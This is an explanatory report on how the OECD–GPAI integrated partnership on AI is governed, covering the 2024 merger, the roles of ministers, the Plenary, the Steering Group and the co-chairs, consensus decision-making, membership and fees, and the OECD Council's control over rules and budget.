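# How the OECD–GPAI integrated partnership on AI is governed

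## What is the integrated partnership, and why did GPAI join the OECD?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an international forum in which governments and experts work on policy for artificial intelligence. It started in 2020 as an initiative of its own. In July 2024 its members merged it with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. The merged body goes by the name "integrated partnership" in official texts and kept GPAI as its brand. (Writers on the European Union's AI law often shorten "general-purpose AI" to the same four letters; the two have nothing to do with each other.)

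The partnership includes every OECD country and eight countries outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union takes part alongside these 46 countries, according to the member list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

*Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat*, a concept note of 26 June 2024, contains the founding rules and sets out four parts (GPAI, 2024). The GPAI Council, where ministers normally meet once a year, gives general direction. The Plenary, where officials from all members meet at least twice a year, makes most decisions. The Steering Group, a smaller body made up of member countries, stakeholder groups and experts, prepares proposals for the Plenary but makes no decisions. The expert community, now more than 500 specialists, provides research and advice. A Secretariat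 of OECD staff serves all four.

GPAI joined the OECD because the OECD's agreement to host GPAI's Secretariat was expiring and the members had failed to negotiate a new one. The members also had older reasons to want a change, including unsteady funding, overlap with the OECD's own work, and a mission that governments and experts interpreted differently.

### The OECD's AI Principles, the common ground

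OECD member governments adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually called the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019 and updated it in 2024. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In June 2019, leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed principles based on it. OECD recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding.

Under the 2019 text, anyone who develops or runs AI systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, keep the systems safe and secure, and be accountable. The text also includes recommendations for governments on research funding, data and infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

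GPAI's rules before the integration, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), reproduced both halves of the same text word for word in an annex. A country that had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation had to endorse this copy before it could join GPAI. The two groups of members therefore agreed on principles long before they were part of the same organisation.

### GPAI before July 2024

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) by Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of the OECD's science and technology directorate. Every G7 government except the United States backed the panel. The United States agreed to support it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. It secured a new name for the body because the Trump administration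 wanted no association with the climate panel. It also supported the OECD as host so that the OECD and the new body would coordinate closely. Canada and France welcomed the convenience, Wyckoff writes, but "what they had really envisioned was an independent institution led by them".

GPAI launched in June 2020 with fifteen founding members and had 29 by 2024. A council of all members held final authority. It met once a year as a Ministerial Council and three times a year, at working level, as an Executive Council, which approved the budget and projects and appointed the experts. Below it, a Steering Committee had six seats for governments and six for experts from fields such as science, industry and the trade unions. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) had earlier listed five government seats and six for others. All the experts belonged to a separate Multistakeholder Expert Group.

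The Secretariat was based at the OECD, but it served only the council and the Steering Committee and had to stay out of the substance of the experts' projects. National institutes in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, supported the experts instead. Each publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD.

Many web pages still describe this arrangement, and the similar names make the mistake easy. The nearest equivalents are these:

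| Until mid-2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | GPAI Council |
| Executive Council | Plenary |
| Steering Committee, with decisions of its own | Steering Group, which only prepares decisions |
| Multistakeholder Expert Group, apart from the OECD's expert network | A single expert community |
| Secretariat hosted by the OECD for a separate body | Secretariat within the OECD's AI programme |
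| Two-thirds vote if a member objected | Consensus |

### What had gone wrong

In a Brookings article, Wyckoff blames three weaknesses. The first was GPAI's structure, in which the Montreal and Paris centres organised all the substantive work. As a result, other members felt that the two founders were in control, and neither those members nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute.

Funding made this worse, because a government can pay an international organisation fairly easily but finds it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institute. To attract members, the founders had also indicated that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Funding stayed uncertain and staff changed often.

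Wyckoff thinks the confusion over GPAI's purpose did the most damage. Experts joined expecting to recommend policy. Several governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted from the start that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates, in forums like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful outputs. Meanwhile the OECD, with a rival network of experts, produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project for tracking AI incidents. This attracted the people who wanted their work to have an effect.

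This account gives the OECD's perspective and was published two months after the merger, so its claim that the merger would solve all three problems was only a forecast. But GPAI's own rules support Wyckoff on two of the points. The 2022 GPAI terms called for members to fund the Secretariat in equal shares but classed the payments as voluntary contributions. They also focused GPAI's work on applying AI principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", so experts who had hoped to write policy had no mandate to do so. The complaint about Canadian and French control depends more on Wyckoff's own account.

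### From a failed negotiation to a merger

Hosting was based on a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement short of a treaty, between Canada, France and the OECD. It was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members negotiated over a successor that year but did not reach agreement. GPAI's concept note records this but gives no cause. Members then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a lasting arrangement. At their December 2023 summit in New Delhi, they also welcomed the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future.

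That group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance structure and find a Secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the existing GPAI brand. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. It sent the working group back to refine the details, with four priorities:

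- retain GPAI's identity and brand;
- foster inclusive participation and representation of countries;
- ensure that the operations serve the members;
- make it easier to engage with experts, including the national support centres, and to develop varied types of output.

The note does not record the arguments against the first option, but some are easy to infer. A Secretariat outside the OECD would have needed a new host and secure funding in less than four months. In a Brookings article, Wyckoff estimates that any new international body would cost five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. A joint body could rely on the OECD's existing budget and rules. The GPAI Secretariat, which wrote the note at the members' request, also promised them lower contributions and an end to "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". It had an interest in the outcome because it was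 itself housed at the OECD.

The drafters spent the remaining weeks on wording. On 4 June the Executive Council approved the proposal on condition that they clarify the role of the support centres. One member, not named in the note, then asked for more on two sensitive matters, the equal footing of all members and the oversight of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and passed it to ministers, who had until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. Under the old rules, members normally had two weeks to object in a written procedure, though the chair could shorten the period. In this case, the hosting arrangement was due to end two days after the deadline.

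Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, some by video link, in a meeting chaired by the Indian minister of state Jitin Prasada. According to the Indian government's account, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), they reached consensus on the future of GPAI "after extensive discussions and deliberations". The new partnership was announced during the two-day summit held around that meeting. It included 44 countries across six continents, according to the OECD (2024).

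### A concept note and a declaration

Ministers announced the integrated partnership in the 2024 New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024), and no treaty underlies it. The declaration restates the partnership's main promises: equal participation, consensus on new members and work priorities, and a single expert community. The detailed rules are in the concept note annexed to the declaration.

Members also did not sign a successor to the memorandum that had caused the trouble. According to GPAI's concept note, financing would follow OECD rules, so nobody needed a memorandum "or any new form of agreement solely for funding purposes". The merger removed the need for most of what negotiators had tried and failed to agree on in 2023.

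The European Union treated both texts as non-binding. Its member states' delegations completed a vote in favour of them on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the summit, and the notice of the result, the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024), is headed "Approval of non-binding instruments". The GPAI terms of 2022 had also ruled out any legally binding rights or obligations.

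A member that thinks the others have broken the founding rules can object and withhold consensus, but it has no treaty to invoke. The rules are also loose in places. Much of the concept note is in the conditional ("the Plenary would..."), several transitional arrangements were still subject to agreement on operational details, and the members may settle their own working methods by consensus. The OECD's procedures and financial regulations, which also apply to the partnership's work, are firmer. A new member completes its entry by exchanging letters with the OECD. The OECD still refers readers to the concept note for the full details of how GPAI works.

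### What members wanted to keep

The first of the four priorities was GPAI's identity and brand. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), issued at the December summit when the hosting talks were already in trouble, ministers reaffirmed their dedication to strengthening GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They wanted it to be a "nodal initiative" in global cooperation on AI. By March 2024 the Executive Council was asking for identity and brand, without mentioning independence. The July declaration recalled the earlier pledge but did not renew it, and announced the merger three paragraphs later.

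According to Wyckoff, independence for Canada and France had meant an institution they led themselves. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid to make* (2024), citing government insiders, reported that India, which chaired GPAI that year, instead wanted it to become the leading authority on AI, with many more members from the Global South, the world's poorer and emerging economies. It also reported that India's technology ministry had spent six months negotiating over "including OECD nations in GPAI". In India's view, the OECD countries were joining GPAI. A separate name mattered to that view, as did a membership open to countries that had no prospect of joining the OECD or no wish to.

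The previous December, Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar had made the political case, telling an audience that the future of AI "should not be left to one or two countries alone" (ThePrint). In GPAI's (2024) report on the July summit, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the outcome as proof of India's leadership in the global debate on AI.

Some of this was salesmanship, since neither founding text gives GPAI any power to regulate, despite the Firstpost headline. The merger also initially reduced the share of members from the group India said it wanted to strengthen. Before the merger, six of GPAI's 28 member countries (about 21%) were outside the OECD. Afterwards, the same six were among 44 members (about 14%). Their smaller share helps explain why a guarantee of equal treatment mattered at least as much to them as the brand.

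Countries that already belonged to both bodies had less at stake. Australia, an OECD member and a founder of GPAI, supported the merger, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources spoke of the need to work together on safe and responsible AI.

Firstpost had also reported plans for 65 member countries. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger, both in February 2026. Ministers met again in New Delhi that month. The co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026) records the ministers' praise for the integrated partnership and the view that expanding its membership "remains an important objective".

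## Who decides what among ministers, the Plenary, the Steering Group and the co-chairs?

Officials take nearly all of the partnership's formal decisions in the Plenary, ministers mostly endorse them, and the co-chairs preside over both bodies and the Steering Group. GPAI's concept note sets out the details:

| Body | Who takes part | Powers | Planned meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Council | Ministers from all members, with senior stakeholder representatives | Gives high-level direction, endorses the Plenary's outputs and decisions, adopts a statement or declaration | Once a year, unless members change this |
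| Plenary | Officials from all members, with stakeholders as observers | Decides on the work programme, the partnership's budget, new members and publications | At least twice a year |
| Steering Group | Some member countries, the EU, stakeholder groups, the Expert Support Centres and the co-chairs of expert working groups | Prepares agendas and proposals, decides nothing | About once a month |

The OECD's current description of GPAI still has the Plenary meeting twice a year, but it now says only that the GPAI Council and the Steering Group meet "regularly".

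### What officials decide and what ministers add

The Plenary draws up and endorses the work programme and budget and oversees how the Secretariat carries them out, although the OECD Council makes the final decision on the overall OECD budget. Delegates meet in person, in Paris or in a member country, and can also join remotely. The Secretariat convenes the meetings and must make the papers available three weeks in advance. This gives delegates time to consult several ministries at home, which matters because a single objection can block a decision.

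The Plenary has kept to its timetable. It first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, according to the record of the following month's GPAI Council meeting (GPAI, 2024). The second meeting took place in Paris from 10 to 12 June 2025 (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2025), and another followed there from 12 to 14 November. The latest known Plenary, from 9 to 11 June 2026, was the fifth (GPAI Tokyo Centre, *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting*, 2026). The numbering implies one more meeting between June 2025 and June 2026, but the centre's reports do not give its date.

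These reports also give some idea of how the work programme comes about. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes a session in November 2025 where the Secretariat presented its proposals for 2026 and delegates discussed them. The proposals included a project on agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal through many steps with limited supervision). Seven months later, the Plenary heard progress reports and discussed future activities. At least in the meetings the centre describes, the Secretariat drafts proposals and the governments respond. However, the centre was there to present its own projects, and its short reports mention no objections or formal decisions, so they are weak evidence of how the Plenary made decisions.

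Ministers have a narrower role. They endorse the Plenary's decisions, which can involve launching a report or welcoming new members, as they did with Malta and Saudi Arabia in February 2026. The concept note does not require the Plenary's decisions to wait for this endorsement, and it contains no procedure for when ministers withhold it. A clash is unlikely because the same governments sit in both bodies, and a minister who disliked a proposal could have an official block it in the Plenary. The GPAI Council has one small power of its own, which is to invite countries outside the partnership to join ministers for a discussion of a particular theme.

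Ministers can therefore skip a meeting without stopping the work, and the events of 2025 suggest that this is roughly what happened.

### The Steering Group

The Steering Group has influence because it works on the agenda, the work programme and membership questions before the Plenary sees them. Everyone in the group, including those who do not represent governments, may propose agenda items and projects. But a proposal takes effect only if the Plenary accepts it, and any member outside the group can still object there.

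The Plenary is supposed to choose the Steering Group for the following year at its last meeting of each year. For the rest of 2024, the founders formed the group by combining two existing bodies. GPAI's old Steering Committee consisted of the governments of India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States also sat on the bureau, or leadership committee, of the OECD's Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO), along with Canada, Colombia, the European Union, Germany, Israel, Korea, Mexico, the Slovak Republic, Slovenia, Switzerland and Türkiye.

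That made fifteen countries and the EU. India and Serbia were the only countries from outside the OECD. The three Expert Support Centres each had a seat, and the co-chairs of ten expert groups also joined.

No later list appears to be public. The OECD now describes the group, which meets between Plenaries and handles the drafts, only by category: "interested member countries", the EU, business, civil society and the centres. Outsiders therefore cannot check which governments prepare the Plenary's decisions in 2026, or whether countries outside the OECD hold a larger share of the seats than in 2024.

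### How consensus works

The Plenary makes every decision by consensus, which means that a proposal passes if no member objects. Unlike a unanimous vote, this does not require every member to say yes, so a government that is lukewarm or has no view can let a proposal through by staying silent. Any member, whatever its size, can block a proposal alone, however many others support it.

Members can also decide between meetings by written procedure. Usually, the Secretariat circulates a text with a deadline, and members who have not objected by then count as agreeing. The concept note itself was agreed this way. The note contains no minimum period for the Plenary's written procedures, and the three-week rule covers only meeting documents. Short deadlines favour governments with enough staff to read and clear a text quickly.

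Because any member can block a decision, delegations do most of their bargaining before a meeting and tend to drop whatever they cannot agree on. The best-documented example is the GPAI Council meeting in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, chaired by the Serbian science minister, Jelena Begović. The session lasted two and a half hours, and delegations had already settled most of the ministers' declaration in earlier drafting sessions.

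Someone suggested adding a reference to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which had a representative at the meeting. Begović recalled the negotiations and proposed keeping to their outcome, since the membership "was not fully aligned" on the reference. She stressed that GPAI would continue to work with UNESCO, and the reference stayed out. The record does not identify the opponents or their reasons. They did not need to persuade the others at the meeting, because the agreed text would stand unless there was consensus to change it.

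Another request came from a member who wanted to delete the word "we" from the start of each sentence, and the chair made the change on the ground that it was not substantive. The edit was trivial, but it shows that under consensus a chair can judge what needs the members' agreement, though members can object to that judgement too.

The declaration mentions gender among the inequalities that GPAI's work should address. A third delegation accepted the text but stated in writing that it understood the term to refer to "the two sexes, male and female", as in article 7.3 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. GPAI printed the statement as a footnote to the meeting record and left the declaration unchanged. Such a footnote lets a government record its disagreement for a domestic audience without blocking the others.

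All delegations then supported the text, but one still needed time for internal approval. Begović concluded that the declaration would count as adopted once every delegation had completed its procedures, and that the Secretariat would publish it only then. This is stricter than the usual silence rule, because a delay by one delegation could have held up the text. The delegation evidently got its approval, since the Belgrade declaration appears in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list of the texts that ministers have adopted.

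The annex to the record names heads of delegation for the EU and 36 of the 44 member countries. It omits Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, New Zealand and Spain. The concept note sets no quorum, and an absent member that raises no objection does not prevent consensus.

The text that survived this process was fairly general. In the declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers affirmed that GPAI would continue to analyse topics from employment and intellectual property to biotechnology and sustainable agriculture. They looked forward to new members, including developing countries. Although the merger five months earlier was supposed to have settled the name, they also confirmed that it was officially GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

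### The co-chairs

At its last meeting of each year, the Plenary designates a chair or co-chairs for the next year by consensus. They can come from any member country or from the EU. From 2025 on, the same people or governments chair the Plenary, the Steering Group and the GPAI Council, so they follow a proposal from its first draft to its endorsement by ministers. Because these bodies don't vote, the chairs' influence comes from steering discussions, suggesting compromises and judging when the members agree, as Begović did in Belgrade.

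| Period | Outside the OECD | OECD member |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | India | Slovak Republic |
| 2025 | Serbia | Slovak Republic |
| 2026 | Singapore | Korea |

Each pair has one country from outside the OECD and one from inside it, but no rule in the concept note requires this. The Plenary could choose two OECD members, two others, or a single chair. The pattern started as a by-product of the merger. India already chaired GPAI and the Slovak Republic already chaired AIGO, so the founders had the two share the Plenary for the rest of 2024. Serbia was next in line at GPAI and kept its turn, with a partner for the Plenary to choose. (Serbia also chaired the Belgrade meeting under a transitional arrangement, a few weeks before its own year began.)

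Singapore and Korea became co-chairs in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). They are therefore the first pair for which the founders had arranged neither place. The members kept the balance when they were free to drop it, which suggests a convention is forming. But one free choice is weak evidence, and the choice for 2027 will be a better test.

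The names for 2027 do not seem to be public as of early December 2026. A Plenary may be close, since the OECD has scheduled a workshop for experts and GPAI delegates at its Paris conference centre on 8 December. Earlier workshops of this kind ran alongside Plenaries, but the OECD's notice, *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*, does not mention a Plenary that week.

The partnership's regular budget does not cover meetings of the GPAI Council, and the chair normally pays for them, whether they take place in its own country or at OECD headquarters. Members may make other financial arrangements, including voluntary contributions. Having the chair pay keeps the common budget small, but it makes the ministers' meeting depend on a government being willing to host it in a given year. It could also deter poorer members from chairing.

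### The meeting planned for Bratislava

The Slovak Republic was to host the next GPAI Council in 2025. Its state secretary Ivan Ivančin announced this in Belgrade, according to Radio Slovakia International's *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*. In the Belgrade declaration, all the ministers committed to "meet again as this grouping in Bratislava".

By May 2025, Slovakia had told its EU partners that it would hold a GPAI summit on 25 and 26 November, "following successful completion of the procedures in GPAI and OECD". Its note, the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025), describes a programme on computing power, energy, investment, safety, agriculture and jobs. Serbia and Slovakia were to form a "Ministerial Bureau" to support the preparations, a body that the concept note does not mention.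 Ministers were to adopt a Bratislava Declaration welcoming GPAI's recent work and giving directions for 2026.

A different AI event, the BratislavAI Forum, took place in Bratislava that week, from 24 to 26 November, and dealt mainly with AI in education. Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised it, according to Radio Slovakia International's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025), whereas Ivančin had come from the ministry for investment and informatisation. The OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, attended, as did ministers and ministry representatives from nearly 40 countries (TASR's *Drucker*, 2025). Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists three parts to the event, none of them a GPAI Council: a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills.

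Cedefop was writing for education specialists and might have left out a GPAI side session, but the other evidence supports its account. The OECD's list of declarations has no entry for 2025. When the co-chairs summed up GPAI's achievements in February 2026, they cited the 2024 Belgrade declaration as the partnership's guide and did not mention Bratislava.

The GPAI Council therefore very probably did not meet in Bratislava as planned. It is unclear whether Slovakia or the members cancelled the meeting, postponed it or let the forum take its place, and no public explanation has come to light. The members did not necessarily break a rule, since they may change how often ministers meet, and budget and resources can also affect the timing.

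The practical damage was limited because officials had already discussed the 2026 work programme in Paris on 12 to 14 November, nearly two weeks before ministers were due to give directions for it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Ministers next met on 20 February 2026, more than fourteen months after Belgrade, on the margins of the much larger AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, chaired the meeting. Cormann gave a keynote speech at the summit the same day (OECD, 2026).

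India hosted the meeting, although the founding rules expect the chairs to host. The concept note defines hosting as paying for the meeting. If that definition applied in New Delhi, India paid for a meeting that two other governments chaired, which the rules permit as one of the "other financial arrangements". Attaching the GPAI Council to a summit that many ministers were already attending makes it easier to get them to attend the Council, but its timing then depends on the summit's organisers.

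The outcome in New Delhi was a "summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs" (GPAI, 2026), in which Teo and Bae give their own account of what ministers said. They typically write that ministers "underscored", "commended" or "highlighted" something, and the members did not have to approve each sentence. The Belgrade declaration, by contrast, opens with "We, the ministers and representatives", and every delegation had to accept its wording.

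The summary lists priorities that ministers raised, including live data on computing capacity and AI investment, an AI policy toolkit for countries inside and outside GPAI, and easier reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. These priorities are more concrete than most of the Belgrade declaration, perhaps because nobody had to negotiate the summary. But a reader cannot tell how many ministers backed the toolkit. A government that disagrees can say it never agreed to the list, and the Plenary still has to decide which projects go into the work programme.

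Neither text is legally binding, so the difference between them is political. The concept note envisaged that the GPAI Council would adopt "a statement or declaration" at its annual meeting. The co-chairs' summary is a statement in the ordinary sense, but the members did not adopt it. The summary does not explain why this form was chosen. Members may have tried and failed to agree on a declaration, or the co-chairs may never have planned one because a side meeting at a large summit leaves little time for drafting.

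The Belgrade declaration therefore remains the last text that GPAI's ministers are known to have agreed on. The officials met again in June 2026, but there is no sign of a later GPAI Council meeting. In Belgrade, ministers named the city where they planned to meet next, but the New Delhi summary gives no place or date for another meeting.

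## Do members outside the OECD have an equal say, and what do the OECD's own bodies control?

In GPAI, members outside the OECD have the same rights as OECD members, including the right to block a decision. But only OECD members vote in the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, which adopts the rules GPAI follows and the budget that pays for most of its work.

### What equal footing covers

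GPAI's concept note defines equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This applies to all discussions and decisions, including those on the work programme, governance processes and the admission of members and observers. Senegal can therefore object to a project, hold up a report or keep out an applicant on the same terms as the United States.

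The note also promised to open Secretariat posts that support GPAI's work to nationals of every member, with selection on merit. In June 2024 the arrangements were still "being put in place". GPAI's members could not complete them alone, because the OECD Council approves the staff regulations under the OECD Convention, the organisation's founding treaty. No public document seems to confirm that the change went through. The promise matters because the Secretariat drafts most of what the members discuss, and officials from India or Brazil might see different problems than colleagues from OECD countries do.

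### Who belongs

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined the partnership in February 2026, raising its membership from 44 countries to 46. Eight of the 46, about 17%, are not OECD members, up from 14% at launch. The OECD's current list shows no later changes.

The European Union also takes part, but the OECD no longer counts it in the same way. The EU was one of GPAI's fifteen founding members in 2020. The list now marks it with an asterisk and a note that it takes part under Supplementary Protocol No. 1 to the OECD Convention, which also governs its role in the OECD itself. The practical effect looks small, since the concept note gives the EU a place in the Steering Group and allows it to chair the partnership.

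Malta's Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects announced on 13 February that GPAI had formally accepted the country's application (*Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Ministers met a week later, so Malta evidently did not need to wait for their endorsement. Saudi Arabia announced its membership at the AI summit in New Delhi, where Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of its data and AI authority, called it the first Arab country to join (Zawya, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership*, 2026).

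In GPAI's New Delhi Declaration, ministers promised to pursue a diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income countries, so neither belongs to the group that the founders most wanted to attract.

### How a country joins

The OECD lists three conditions, which a country must continue to meet after it joins:

- adherence to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence;
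- a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and internationally;
- the capacity to nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work.

An interested country first emails the Secretariat. After a preliminary examination, the country may be invited to fill in an application form showing how it meets the conditions. The members see the form exactly as submitted. While they consider it, they may let the applicant take part in meetings and activities. If no member objects, the country is invited to join and exchanges letters with the OECD. There is no annual deadline for applications.

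The first condition requires new applicants to adhere to the OECD Recommendation itself, which is stricter than what some existing members had to do. By December 2023, eight countries outside the OECD had adhered to it, according to an OECD (2024) report: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among them but already belonged to GPAI, because they had endorsed the copy of the Recommendation in GPAI's old terms of reference.

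Adhering does not automatically make a country a member. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered by the end of 2023, but none is on GPAI's list of members. It is unclear whether they applied.

The second condition has no threshold or test, so it leaves more to political judgement. Human rights organisations have long criticised Saudi Arabia's government, yet no member blocked its application. Alghamdi pointed instead to the country's work on AI policy, saying it had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's online AI observatory, the third-highest number in the world. The members have not published their reasons for admitting either country.

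Because new members are admitted by consensus, the eight countries outside the OECD have real power over who joins. India could block an applicant that all 38 OECD members supported, though any OECD member could also block a developing country that India wanted to admit. Members can no longer override such an objection with a two-thirds vote.

The concept note brought in "all current GPAI and OECD countries" but has no rule for a country that joins the OECD later. On a literal reading, such a country would still need the consent of every GPAI member to join the partnership.

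### Who pays

OECD members pay for GPAI through their contributions to the organisation's core budget, which is the Secretariat's main source of funding. GPAI members outside the OECD each pay EUR 20,000 a year. Members can also make voluntary contributions, for example to a particular project.

The new fee is 63% lower than the EUR 54,000 per member charged before the merger. Some countries outside the OECD also take part in AIGO, the OECD's working party on AI, as "Participants", a status for non-members that normally carries a fee. Under GPAI's concept note, GPAI members with this status pay only the GPAI fee.

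Every member outside the OECD pays the same amount. Malta, with a little over half a million people, pays as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A flat fee fits the idea of equal members, though it is a heavier burden for a small or poor country. If all eight countries pay in full, they contribute EUR 160,000 a year in total, a few per cent of what Wyckoff estimated any new international body would need.

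The low fee makes membership affordable but gives these countries little financial leverage. If one of them left, the partnership would lose EUR 20,000, whereas a large OECD country that cut its contribution to the core budget could affect the whole organisation, including GPAI's Secretariat.

### What the OECD Council controls

The OECD Council consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission, according to the OECD's terms of reference for its network of AI experts. Under the OECD Convention, each member country has one vote, and decisions normally require all members to agree. The Commission takes part without a vote. India, Brazil and the other six GPAI members outside the OECD have no vote on the Council.

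The difference is clearest in the budget. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget by consensus, including the fee for countries outside the OECD, so any of those eight countries can object to a fee increase. But the concept note describes this approval as "ultimately" part of the adoption of the overall OECD budget, which the Secretary-General submits to the OECD Council. OECD members can object to GPAI's spending in both the Plenary and the Council, while countries outside the OECD can object only in the Plenary.

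This is a loss compared with the old GPAI, where the Executive Council approved the budget and all members had a seat. The concept note's paragraph on budget approval was among the passages clarified in June 2024 at a member's request.

GPAI also follows the OECD's general rules, including its rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. Plenary meetings take place in English or French, the OECD's two official languages. The concept note does not specify what happens if a working method chosen by GPAI's members conflicts with an OECD rule. Members outside the OECD would have no vote if the OECD Council changed the rules.

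The same is true of the OECD AI Principles, which the partnership is based on. Non-members can adhere to them, but the OECD Council formally decides whether to amend them.

In the July 2024 declaration, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both the OECD Recommendation and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The UNESCO text has much wider international backing, since nearly every country belongs to UNESCO. The Belgrade declaration omitted it five months later, when the other OECD countries were also taking part. The objectors are unknown, so the omission is only weak evidence that the merger moved GPAI towards the OECD's standards.

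The table shows where a country outside the OECD can block a decision and where it cannot:

| Decision | Body that takes it | Can a country outside the OECD block it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI's work programme and publications | Plenary | Yes |
| New GPAI members and observers | Plenary | Yes |
| GPAI's own budget and the fee for non-OECD members | Plenary, then the OECD Council as part of the overall budget | Only in the Plenary |
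| OECD rules of procedure and staff regulations | OECD Council | No |
| Changes to the OECD AI Principles | OECD Council | No |
| OECD papers on AI outside GPAI | DPC or another OECD committee | Normally no |

### How equal is that?

No independent assessment of equal footing in practice appears to exist, so the rules and a thin public record have to serve instead.

The evidence partly supports the view that members outside the OECD have an equal say. GPAI decides by consensus, so Serbia can block a decision just as Germany can, which is more power than many international bodies give their smaller or poorer members. Countries outside the OECD have also held half of the co-chair positions. The OECD Council seems unlikely to overturn GPAI's decisions routinely, because the OECD governments on the Council have already accepted them in the Plenary.

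The less favourable reading is that a veto lets India stop a project it dislikes, but not make the OECD fund one it wants. If the OECD Council cut the organisation's AI budget, the eight countries outside the OECD could not prevent it, even if the cut ended a project that mattered mainly to them. Governments might make such a cut for reasons unrelated to GPAI, such as pressure on the OECD's overall budget, so their earlier agreement in the Plenary would offer little protection.

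Both readings are partly correct, because equal footing strongly protects non-OECD countries against unwanted decisions within GPAI but only weakly guarantees resources and gives them no share in running the OECD. The public record contains no identified case of a non-OECD country using its veto, or of the OECD Council changing GPAI's budget against such a country's wishes.

### The Digital Policy Committee and AIGO

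The OECD also has its own committees that work on AI. The main one is the Digital Policy Committee (DPC). The OECD Council established it in 1982 as a committee on information, computer and communications policy, and it took its present name in 2024.

In early 2022 the committee turned an informal expert group on national AI policies into an official body, AIGO. In older documents, AIGO can instead mean the expert group that did the preparatory work for the OECD's AI Principles in 2018 and 2019.

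AIGO oversees the DPC's work on AI policy, according to the OECD's description of the working party. It reviews how governments design and carry out national AI strategies, supervises data collection for the OECD's online AI observatory, and tries to anticipate new technologies. It also develops tools for managing AI risks. Its main priority is to help governments put the AI Principles into practice, including through contacts with countries outside the OECD.

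Most of AIGO's delegates are national officials responsible for AI policy. OECD members and the DPC's partner countries nominate them, and the European Commission and four stakeholder groups also take part. A partner country with Participant status can attend and contribute to ordinary meetings over a long period, but it normally does not take part in decisions. An official from Brazil or Singapore could therefore be able to veto a decision in GPAI's Plenary but only contribute to the discussion in AIGO.

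AIGO supplied much of GPAI's first leadership after the merger, including the Slovak co-chair. Of the 15 countries and the EU in the first Steering Group, eleven owed their place solely to AIGO, two (India and Serbia) solely to GPAI, and three to both. Despite AIGO's large share, non-OECD countries were represented almost in proportion to their share of the whole membership, with India and Serbia making up about 13% of the countries in the group.

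### Do AIGO and the Plenary still work separately?

AIGO probably still exists as a separate body, but public documents do not show whether it meets on its own or jointly with the Plenary. *VÍZIA AI PRE SLOVENSKO*, a draft AI strategy from Slovakia's investment and informatisation ministry (MIRRI SR) dated 18 December 2025, refers to the country's active representation in "OECD bodies (AIGO, GPAI)". Slovakia chaired AIGO and co-chaired GPAI, so its ministry should know the difference. However, this passing mention does not establish how often AIGO meets or with whom.

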